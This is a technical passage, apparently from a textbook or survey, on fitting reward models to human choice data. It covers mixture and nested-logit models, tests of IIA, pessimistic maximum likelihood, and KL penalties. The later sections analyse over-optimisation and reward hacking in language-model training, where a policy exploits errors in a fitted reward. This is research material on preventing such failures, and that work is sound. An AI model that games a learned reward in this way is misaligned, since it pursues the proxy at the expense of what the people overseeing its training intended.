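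Decoys may matter less for trajectories than for products in a catalogue. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the decoy effect appeared when numbers described every attribute, but typically not when people experienced the options or saw an attribute in a picture. A designer can reduce the remaining risk by varying which clips appear together and by leaving out clips that are worse than another clip on every feature, which people seldom pick anyway.

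### People who differ

Suppose half of a group of passengers have a weight of 2 on speed, the other half have a weight of −2, and the learner doesn't know who answered which question. The pooled answers to any two-option question about speed then split evenly, so the fitted weight is 0, as if nobody cared about speed.

Larger choice sets can reveal the disagreement. If the clips are slow, medium and fast, with speeds one unit apart, the group picks them 44%, 12% and 44% of the time. People who didn't care about speed would pick each clip a third of the time, and no single weight on speed can make both extremes more popular than the middle.

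If the learner knows who gave each answer, it can fit a weight vector for each person, with a shared prior to help those who answered few queries. Otherwise it can use a mixed logit model, which averages the softmax probabilities over a distribution of weight vectors. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use a version with M weight vectors w₁, …, w_M. For each query, one of them applies with probability αₘ, and the person ranks the options by the Plackett-Luce model:

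P(ranking) = sum over m of αₘ × (Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking under wₘ).

The components can stand for different people or for one person's moods, such as a usually timid driver in a hurry.

Pairs aren't generally enough to separate the components, as the example of speed shows. Myers and colleagues adapt a theorem by Zhao, Piech and Xia, under which rankings of K options determine a mixture of M components if M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!, apart from exceptional cases. This condition is met by rankings of six options for two components, and by rankings of eight for three to six components. It is sufficient but not necessary, and it doesn't assume that the reward is linear, so shorter rankings might be enough when the features are known.

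The likelihood of a mixture is not concave. Renumbering the M components leaves it unchanged, so it usually has at least M! equally good maxima. Because a single Metropolis-Hastings chain tends to stay near one peak, Myers and colleagues sample from the posterior by running 100 separate chains and keeping only the last state of each.

In simulations with two components and 15 rankings of six items each, the mixture model's error fell as rankings accumulated, while the median error of a single weight vector stayed roughly constant. Overestimating the number of components, M, seems fairly harmless. When there were five true components, assuming five or seven worked best, and only assuming one did significantly worse.

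They also ran two studies with people. In one, 24 people ranked clips of a simulated lunar lander, following an instruction to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The instruction varied at random between queries, and the learner never saw it. In the other, 13 pairs of people with possibly different preferences ranked clips of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. In both studies, choosing queries by mutual information led to faster learning than choosing them at random. In the lander study, it reached the same final accuracy with about 35% fewer queries.

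These results show that the queries were good, but not that a mixture is needed to describe people's choices. To test that, Myers and colleagues compared the mixture with a simple baseline that adds up the features of the top-ranked clips and scales the total to length 1. On held-out rankings for the lander, the average log-likelihood was −5.91 for the mixture and −8.23 for the baseline (p < 0.001). For the banana, it was −4.70 for the mixture and −5.21 for the baseline (p = 0.11). Giving all 720 orders of six clips equal probability would score −6.58, so the baseline did worse than guessing on the lander. Beating it is therefore weak evidence of how the mixture would compare with a single weight vector fitted by maximum likelihood.

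### Noise that depends on the query

The temperature can vary between individual queries as well as between query formats, because some comparisons are harder than others. If this variation is unrelated to the features, it mainly shrinks all the weights. If the temperature varies with the features, the trade-offs between them change too.

Suppose speed and clearance both have a weight of 1, but differences in clearance are hard to see on a screen, so queries about speed have a temperature of 1 and queries about clearance a temperature of 2. If every query varies only one of the two features, the fitted weights are 1 for speed and 0.5 for clearance, and a planner would give up twice as much clearance for each unit of speed as the person would. Queries in which the person trades one feature against the other help correct this, because the same temperature applies to the whole query. At any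 temperature, a person who values the two features equally chooses one more unit of speed over one more unit of clearance half the time.

Careless clicks also distort trade-offs between features, because they shrink the fitted weight more for features with a wide range in the queries. If a person with a weight of 3 clicks at random on 5% of pairwise queries, the fitted weight is 2.8 when the options always differ by half a unit, but only 1.8 when they always differ by two units. Under the softmax model, a weight of 3 would make mistakes very rare at the larger gap, so fitting the observed mistakes requires a much smaller weight.

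When the designer knows the relative temperatures of the queries, for instance from repeated questions, dividing each query's features by its temperature corrects the fit and keeps the loss convex. Estimating the temperatures or the rate of random clicks together with w generally makes the loss non-convex.

### When the person won't choose

Some people shown two clips will say that the clips are equally good. In 1970 Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow this answer. If δ is the first clip's reward minus the second's, the probabilities of preferring the first, preferring the second and calling a tie are proportional to exp(δ/2), exp(−δ/2) and a constant ν. Under this model, discarding ties only makes the estimate less precise, because the probability of preferring the first clip among the remaining answers is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. Keeping ties adds information,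 since they suggest that δ is close to zero, and the loss stays convex when log ν is added as a parameter.

A person may also refuse to choose because one trajectory is much faster and the other much safer. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) call this answer incomparability in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, and treat it as a sign that the person has several objectives and no fixed trade-off between them. In their model, each trajectory gets a separate reward for each objective, and the person can give four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable.

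Their model is a softmax over these answers. The scores for the two preferences are plus and minus half the sum of the differences in the objectives. Indifference has a constant score α, and incomparability has a constant β plus a term that grows with the spread of the differences. Suppose there are two objectives, α = 0.5, β = 0 and the spread term has coefficient γ = 1. If the first clip is better by 3 on both objectives, the person prefers it 88% of the time. If it is better by 3 on one and worse by 3 on the other, the person calls the clips incomparable 95% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model of the summed reward would give each clip in that second pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

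With this extra answer, the fit is no longer convex. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, the loss cannot be convex in the differences between objectives if the model gives the four answers sensible roles. Roughly, this is because incomparability must be the most likely answer at two opposite extremes (much faster but less safe, and much safer but slower), while indifference must be the most likely in between.

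The answers determine the sum of the objectives, but with three or more objectives, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. With two, the learner can recover the objectives up to their order if γ is known. Recovering this much with d features takes at least d(d + 1)/2 different feature differences, or 10 for the four driving features, whereas a single reward needs four. These results are theoretical and concern pairs, so they don't show how often real labellers would use the fourth answer or what it would mean in a ranking.

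### Judging where a clip leads

The linear model adds up the reward within a clip, but people may also consider what would happen next. When comparing two short sequences of moves, a chess player who cares only about winning will probably prefer the one that captures the queen.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024) model such a person in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* as scoring a clip by what they call the bootstrapped return, which is the clip's summed reward plus V(s), the future reward the person expects from its final state s. Knox and colleagues earlier proposed an alternative, the cumulative advantage, which scores each action by how far it falls short of the best available one. Both scores depend on the person's beliefs about the environment, which may be wrong. The table shows whether a learner with unlimited answers and a correct model of the environment recovers a reward that matches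 the person's goals.

| How the person scores clips | Learner fits summed reward | Learner fits advantage | Learner fits reward plus V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Reward plus V | Not generally | Not generally | Yes |

Adding a term V for the value of the final state is fairly safe. If the person doesn't look ahead, the fit can set V to zero and only loses some precision. If V is linear in known features of the final state, it only adds columns to φ, so the loss remains convex. The clips have to vary enough to separate the value of ending in a state from the reward for passing through it.

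In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one of them believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. Their choices differed, yet the learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-state clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V then cancels. V also cancels when K clips all end in the same state, but this requirement restricts what a designer can show.

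Ignoring V can lead a learner to recover the wrong reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers people who compare single steps from the same starting state. The reward of that state cancels, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. A learner that assumes people judge summed reward then recovers V plus a constant and returns it as the reward. With longer clips, it recovers a blend of reward and value.

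Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show what can happen when people's choices take later rewards into account. A waiting state gives zero reward, a stepping stone gives −1 per step, and a goal beyond it gives a large reward but sends the agent back to the waiting state for a long time. The person values the stepping stone highly because the goal comes next. An agent trained on the learned reward stays on the stepping stone forever and receives −1 at every step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues cite the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which learned rewards partly reflected anticipated rewards, as evidence that people do look ahead. The rest of their case consists of proofs and constructed examples.

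### What a wrong model still gets right

The result by Pukdee and colleagues for pairs also holds for best-of-K choices. When the softmax model is wrong, the maximum-likelihood estimate still converges under the usual conditions, but to the softmax model closest to the person's actual choice probabilities, with each choice set weighted by how often the person saw it.

The model can therefore fit the choice sets in the data very well and still fit others poorly. In the left-right example, a weight of ln 2 predicts the three-way choices perfectly, but it also predicts that the passenger picks the right-hand clip over a single left-hand clip 67% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Testing on held-out queries with the same mix of clips would not reveal this error.

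The softmax model can fit choices well even if people have no reward in mind. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly whenever the winner and the loser in each pair come independently from two sources. For example, a developer might label every response from a strong language model as better than every response from a weak one. The learned reward for a response is then the log of the ratio of the strong model's probability of producing it to the weak model's, regardless of what a reader would think of it.

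Conclusions about order are sturdier than conclusions about size. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, keep the assumption of independent noise with the same distribution for every option, but require only that its density be log-concave and its variance at most V. This covers Gumbel, normal and logistic noise. The better of two options then wins more than half of their comparisons, and if its utility is higher by ε, it wins with a probability of at least

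1/2 + min(1/3, ε/(2√(6V))).

With Gumbel noise and a reward gap of 1, the bound guarantees that people choose the better of two options at least 66% of the time, and the true probability is 73%. The algorithm splits rankings into pairs and counts wins, so it can recover the order of the options without knowing the noise distribution. This is harder when people only pick the best of K options, because the number of answers needed depends on how often the least popular option is chosen.

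The guarantee applies to a fixed list of items that people rank repeatedly. When people see each trajectory only once, the learner has to rely on features, and the shape of the noise can then affect the weights. In 1983 the economist Paul Ruud gave conditions under which assuming the wrong noise distribution changes the length of w but not its direction. Normally distributed features satisfy these conditions, but the features in carefully selected queries may not. Neither the guarantee nor Ruud's result covers near copies, whose noise is correlated. In the left-right example, counting wins in the three-way choices would put the right-hand clip first, although the passenger likes all three equally.

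When the model is wrong, the inverse Hessian is no longer a reliable estimate of the variance. The sandwich formula from the section on pairwise comparisons still works, but it measures uncertainty around the best approximation, not around the person's true weights.

### Testing for IIA

Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published a test of IIA in 1984. Fit the model to all the answers, giving an estimate ŵ with covariance matrix C. Then remove one option from the choice sets, discard the answers that picked it, and fit again, giving ŵₛ and Cₛ. Under IIA the remaining answers still follow a softmax with the same weights, so the two estimates should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

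(ŵₛ − ŵ)ᵀ (Cₛ − C)⁻¹ (ŵₛ − ŵ),

which, with many answers and an invertible Cₛ − C, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom if IIA holds.

For the passengers who disagree about speed, the fit to all three clips gives a weight of 0. Without the fast clip and the answers that picked it, the slow clip beats the medium one 44 to 12, and the weight is about −1.3. With enough answers, the test would detect this difference.

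The test fails in the left-right example because removing one of the left-hand clips leaves the right-hand clip ahead by two to one, so the second fit also gives ln 2. The designer has to ask some people about all three clips and others about one clip from each side. The two estimates would then approach 0.69 and 0. With n answers to each kind of question, each estimate has a variance of about 4/n, so about 130 answers to each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% level.

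In simulations published in 2007, Simon Cheng and J. Scott Long found that tests of this kind, which reuse the same data, often reject IIA at the wrong rate even in fairly large samples. Asking separate questions with different choice sets is more trustworthy, but it uses part of the labelling budget.

Designers with only pairwise data can run a weaker check, which is whether the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, they should prefer A to C 69% of the time. The passenger who likes both sides equally passes this check because all the pairs split evenly, but still violates IIA when all three clips appear together.

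### Nested logit and probit

The nested logit model puts similar options into groups called nests. The person first picks a nest and then an option within it. Write μ for a number between 0 and 1. A nest's probability is proportional to

[sum of exp(rⱼ/μ) over the options j in the nest]^μ,

and within the nest the person chooses by a softmax with temperature μ. With μ = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and as μ approaches 0, identical options count as one. In the grid experiment by Bobu and colleagues, a nest of three right-hand paths with μ of about 0.26 would reproduce the left's share of 41%, which lies between the softmax and LESS predictions.

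For a fixed μ the loss is still convex in w, so a designer can fit the weights for several values of μ and keep the best fit. Estimating μ and w together loses the guarantee of a single minimum. The computation takes hardly longer than for a softmax, but the designer has to decide in advance which trajectories belong together. This is easy when the groups are left and right, but much harder when the clips differ only gradually.

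In the probit model, the noise can be correlated between any two options, so it needs no nests. If the noise of the two left-hand clips has a correlation of 0.8 and all three clips have equal rewards and noise variances, the passenger picks the right-hand clip 43% of the time. This probability rises from a third to a half as the correlation increases from 0 to 1.

If the covariance matrix is known, the probit loss is also convex in w. But the probability of a best-of-K choice is an integral over K − 1 dimensions, and with more than three or four options it has to be simulated for every query at every step of the fit. The covariance is rarely known, and for a fixed set of four options it has five free parameters after setting the scale. Since trajectories change from query to query, the designer would have to make the correlation a function of the trajectories' features, much as LESS does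 with similarity. Estimating that function along with w again makes the problem non-convex.

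## Does a well-fitted reward lead to good behaviour?

A policy that maximises the fitted reward can behave badly even if people choose exactly according to the softmax model, the features leave nothing out, and the fitted weights predict new choices well. The error bound on w limits the typical error in reward gaps between options that people compared, but a planner picks the option with the highest fitted reward from all those available. This favours options whose rewards the fit overestimates, and the largest overestimates tend to occur where there is the least data.

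### A failure with four actions

Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example small enough to work through by hand. There is one state, the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and the policy has to choose one of four actions. The third feature is zero for every action, and its weight only makes the weights sum to zero. Of n pairwise comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃. Nobody compares a₄, the best action, with anything. With many answers, the fitted rewards depend on who wins the single comparison of a₂ with a₃:

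| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if a₃ wins | Fitted reward if a₂ wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | −1.36 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | −1.46 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The comparisons of a₁ with a₂ determine the second weight accurately, but the first weight depends on a single comparison of a₂ with a₃. Since a₂ is worse than a₃ by 1, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If a₂ wins, the likelihood keeps rising with the first weight, and only the bound ‖w‖ ≤ 2 limits that weight, to about 1.36. The greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest fitted reward, then chooses a₁ and receives −0.9 instead of 0.1.

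The expected loss therefore stays at about 0.27 as n grows, and is slightly higher when n is small. Zhu and colleagues state a weaker result, that the loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, and write out the proof for n above 500.

Meanwhile, the fit looks excellent. When a₂ wins, the first weight is wrong by 2.36, but it affects only one comparison in n, so it adds 2.36/√n to the typical error in the reward gaps. With 10,000 comparisons that is 0.024, which would barely show on held-out queries with the same mix.

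The example depends on a direction about which the comparisons give little information, however many are collected. If 1% of the 10,000 comparisons had been between a₂ and a₃, the first weight would have had a standard error of about 0.23, and the greedy policy would almost never have failed. Such directions are hard to avoid with a language model because it has thousands of features.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

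Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to choose the policy with the best worst case among the weight vectors that the data leave plausible. Write φ̄(π) for the average features of what policy π does, Σ for the average of xxᵀ over the feature differences x in the data, and f for the error bound on the weights. The method has four steps:

1. Fit ŵ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence set of all permitted w for which √[(w − ŵ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(w − ŵ)] is at most f. With probability at least 1 − δ, it contains the true weights. The set is narrow in directions that the data test often and wide in the others.
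3. Give each policy its lowest value over the ellipsoid in step 2, measured relative to a reference feature vector v. This score is ŵ·(φ̄(π) − v) − f·c(π), where c(π) = √[(φ̄(π) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ̄(π) − v)].
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The term c(π) measures coverage. It is smaller the more often the comparisons varied the features that distinguish π from the reference.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy loses at most 2f·c(π\*), where π\* is the best policy. This holds because, if the true weights lie in the confidence set, no policy's score exceeds its true value relative to v. The chosen policy also scores at least as high as π\*, so its loss can't exceed the difference between the true value of π\* and the score of π\*, which is at most 2f·c(π\*). The data therefore need to cover only the best policy well. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, if all we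 know is that c(π\*) is at most some number Λ, no method can guarantee a loss below the order of Λ√(d/n).

In the four-action example, take v = 0, n = 10,000 and, for illustration, f = 0.05. Then c(a₄) is √(n/(n − 1)), which is almost exactly 1. (The paper prints this without the square root.) The value is this small even though nobody compared a₄ with anything, because the feature that separates a₄ from a₃ also separates a₁ from a₂, which people compared thousands of times. For a₁ and a₂, c is about 100, so each incurs a penalty of 5. Even after a₂ has won its lucky comparison, the scores of a₁ to a₄ are −3.5, −3.6, 0 and 0.05, so the policy correctly picks a₄.

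Zhu and colleagues simulated this example 100 times at each of several sample sizes from 10 to 500. As the sample size grew, the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate on the data shrank and the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero, but the greedy policy kept losing reward.

### The choice of reference

The reference vector v is included because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If the data contain only comparisons between two actions, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0), setting v = 0 makes the penalty on both actions grow without limit as λ goes to zero, whereas setting v = (1, 0) keeps c at most 1. Subtracting v changes the penalties but not which policy has the highest fitted reward.

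Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. In their four-action example this is φ(a₂), since a₂ appears in every comparison, and the method fails with that choice. With the same n and f, the score is 0.05 for a₁, 0 for a₂ and below −3 for both a₃ and a₄, whichever action won the single comparison. The pessimistic policy therefore picks a₁ and loses 1 every time, whereas the greedy policy makes that mistake only 27% of the time. More data don't help, because f shrinks like 1/√n while c(a₄) grows like √n.

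This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is weak when c(π\*) is large. The data can't establish whether a₁ and a₂ are better or worse than a₃ and a₄, so the pessimistic method chooses from whichever pair contains the reference. A designer would do better to choose a reference behaviour already known to be acceptable, even if it isn't the most common in the data.

### Trajectories

When options are trajectories, φ̄(π) is the average of their total features under π. This average depends on how often the policy visits each state, so computing it requires knowing the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Zhu and colleagues assume that the learner knows the dynamics and obtain a guarantee of the same form.

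Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption of a linear reward. Their confidence set contains every reward function, from a class the designer chooses, whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the maximum. When the dynamics are unknown, they build a second confidence set for the dynamics and plan for the worst case over both. Planning for the worst case over such a set is computationally hard in general, so they suggest replacing the confidence-set constraint with a penalty in practice. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the version with unknown dynamics intractable and proposes a tractable algorithm. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses pessimism to guide data collection, combining worst-case planning over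 rewards and dynamics with a choice of which trajectories to compare.

Zhan and colleagues' guarantee requires the data to cover whole trajectories of the target policy, and their lower bounds show that such a condition is necessary in their setting. The condition is demanding. For example, if a task has 20 steps, actions don't affect later states, and the policy that produced the data takes the right action half the time, only about one trajectory in a million has the right action at every step, although half of them have it at any given step.

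Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that coverage of individual state-action pairs can be enough if the reward is a sum over steps and the learner's function classes are rich enough. Their bound on the loss is of order H²√(C/n), where H is the number of steps, n is the number of trajectories, and C is the largest ratio of the target policy's frequency to the data's frequency for any pair. In the example, C is 2. For numerical scores, they prove that the factor H² is unavoidable. With a reward label at every step, the factor would be H. Their bound for pairwise comparisons has the same leading term, up to constants from the preference model. By this bound, if the trajectories are twice as long, 16 times as many are needed to reach the same absolute loss.

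### Staying near the starting policy

Developers of language models usually control the policy instead of computing a confidence set for the reward. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they typically maximise

average fitted reward − η · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this stage of training, η sets the strength of the penalty, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved. The best policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(response) · exp(fitted reward/η).

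Zhu and colleagues regard their analysis as a theoretical rationale for such penalties, because staying close to π₀ keeps the policy within the region that the data cover. But the penalty is a rough substitute for pessimism, since it depends on how probable a response was under π₀, which may differ from how precisely the comparisons determine its reward. In the four-action example, suppose that π₀ picks each action equally often, η is 1 and a₂ has won its comparison. The new policy then picks a₁ or a₂ 80% of the time, and the average true reward falls from −0.45 to −0.74. The greedy policy would get −0.90, so the penalty helps, but the trained policy is still worse than π₀.

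*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a "last-resort hedge" that does not correct errors in the reward. It also gives two examples of recent large training runs that succeeded without the penalty. One of them used rule-based rewards, so that run is weak evidence that the penalty is unnecessary for rewards fitted to people's choices.

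A developer can combine the penalty with an estimate of uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single fitted reward with a distribution of plausible rewards r, and show that the pessimistic version of the objective then uses

−η log(average of exp(−r/η)).

If r is normally distributed with mean m and variance s², this adjusted reward equals m − s²/(2η). Suppose one response has a mean reward of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With η = 1, their adjusted rewards are 1.5 and 1.78, so the second response scores higher. A very large η gives the average reward, and a very small η gives the worst case. Developers already use both rules to combine several reward models.

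*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the same reasoning to DPO, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO also treats the reward implied by the comparisons as exact, and the paper adds pessimism to it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that, for linear rewards, its regulariser is equivalent to pessimism over a confidence set around the maximum-likelihood estimate.

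### Over-optimisation in language models

Over-optimisation occurs when further increases in the fitted reward lower the true reward. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. As the policy moved away from the initial policy, the gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between them, then fell.

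The reward model's training data covers the policy's outputs less well as the policy changes. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures this with the coefficient √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence of the policy's outputs from the training data. If the policy always gives a response that makes up 1% of the training data, the coefficient is 10. The paper splits the coefficient into one part for changes in the prompts and another for changes in the policy.

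In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much additional comparisons help. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained networks with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its pairwise preferences. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and used the learned reward to select the best of N, for N up to 8,192. They recorded the highest average gold reward achieved at any N.

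This peak rose slowly with the number of comparisons n. For the smallest network and noiseless labels, the curve a + b√(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in n. A curve in log n fit about as well (99.0%), but the square-root form fit significantly better for the two larger networks. The pattern persisted when Bradley-Terry noise reversed a third of the labels.

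Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a model in which the true rewards of responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation s. If a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt and the policy's KL divergence is at most D, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

s√(2 · min(D, log(1 + 2pn))).

The allowed divergence should therefore grow roughly like log n. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. The bound applies to every method of learning from the comparisons, including pessimistic ones. It assumes that rewards are independent, so comparing some responses gives no information about the others. With good features, comparisons do give information about other responses, as they did for a₄, and extra data can help much more.

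The experiment is also a limited guide to practice. The researchers found the best N using the gold reward, which a developer can't observe, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. They propose testing human preferences and policy training next.

The experimental evidence for pessimism is encouraging but incomplete. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which pessimistic adjustments or ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation. In one of the cited papers, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) state in the title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Much of the more recent work on pessimism concerns guarantees that hold only under the coverage assumptions described above.

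### New comparisons and larger choice sets

If people can still answer questions, the learner can ask them about the behaviour the planner selects. Wang and colleagues do this by keeping a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the reinforcement-learning algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the learner checks whether all the functions in the set give it roughly the same advantage over a fixed reference trajectory. If they do, the learner returns that value. If they don't, it has a person compare the two trajectories several times and removes the functions that no longer fit. The number of questions depends on the complexity of the reward and the accuracy required, but not directly on how many trajectories the algorithm tries.

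In the four-action example, 21 comparisons of a₂ with a₃ instead of one would cut the chance of getting the first weight's sign wrong from 27% to about 1%.

K-way questions can also fill such gaps. Suppose every query showed all four actions and the person picked the best. Each answer would be as informative about the first weight as a comparison of a₂ with a₃, and as informative about the second as a comparison of a₁ with a₂. After 21 answers, the chance of a wrong sign for the first weight would again be about 1%.

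This works only because the four options vary in both features. If n − 1 queries each showed K versions of a₁ and a₂, the first weight would still depend on a single answer, however large K was. Zhu and colleagues extend the pessimistic guarantee to rankings by computing Σ from all the pairs in each choice set. They point out that the gap between ordinary and pessimistic maximum likelihood remains.

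Optimisation can also go well beyond the responses in the choice sets. Best-of-8,192 selection draws from the top 1/8,192 of the starting policy's output, but if people rank nine responses from that policy, only about one query in 900 contains a response in that range. Showing people outputs of the optimised policy supplies the missing examples, but further optimisation changes those outputs again.
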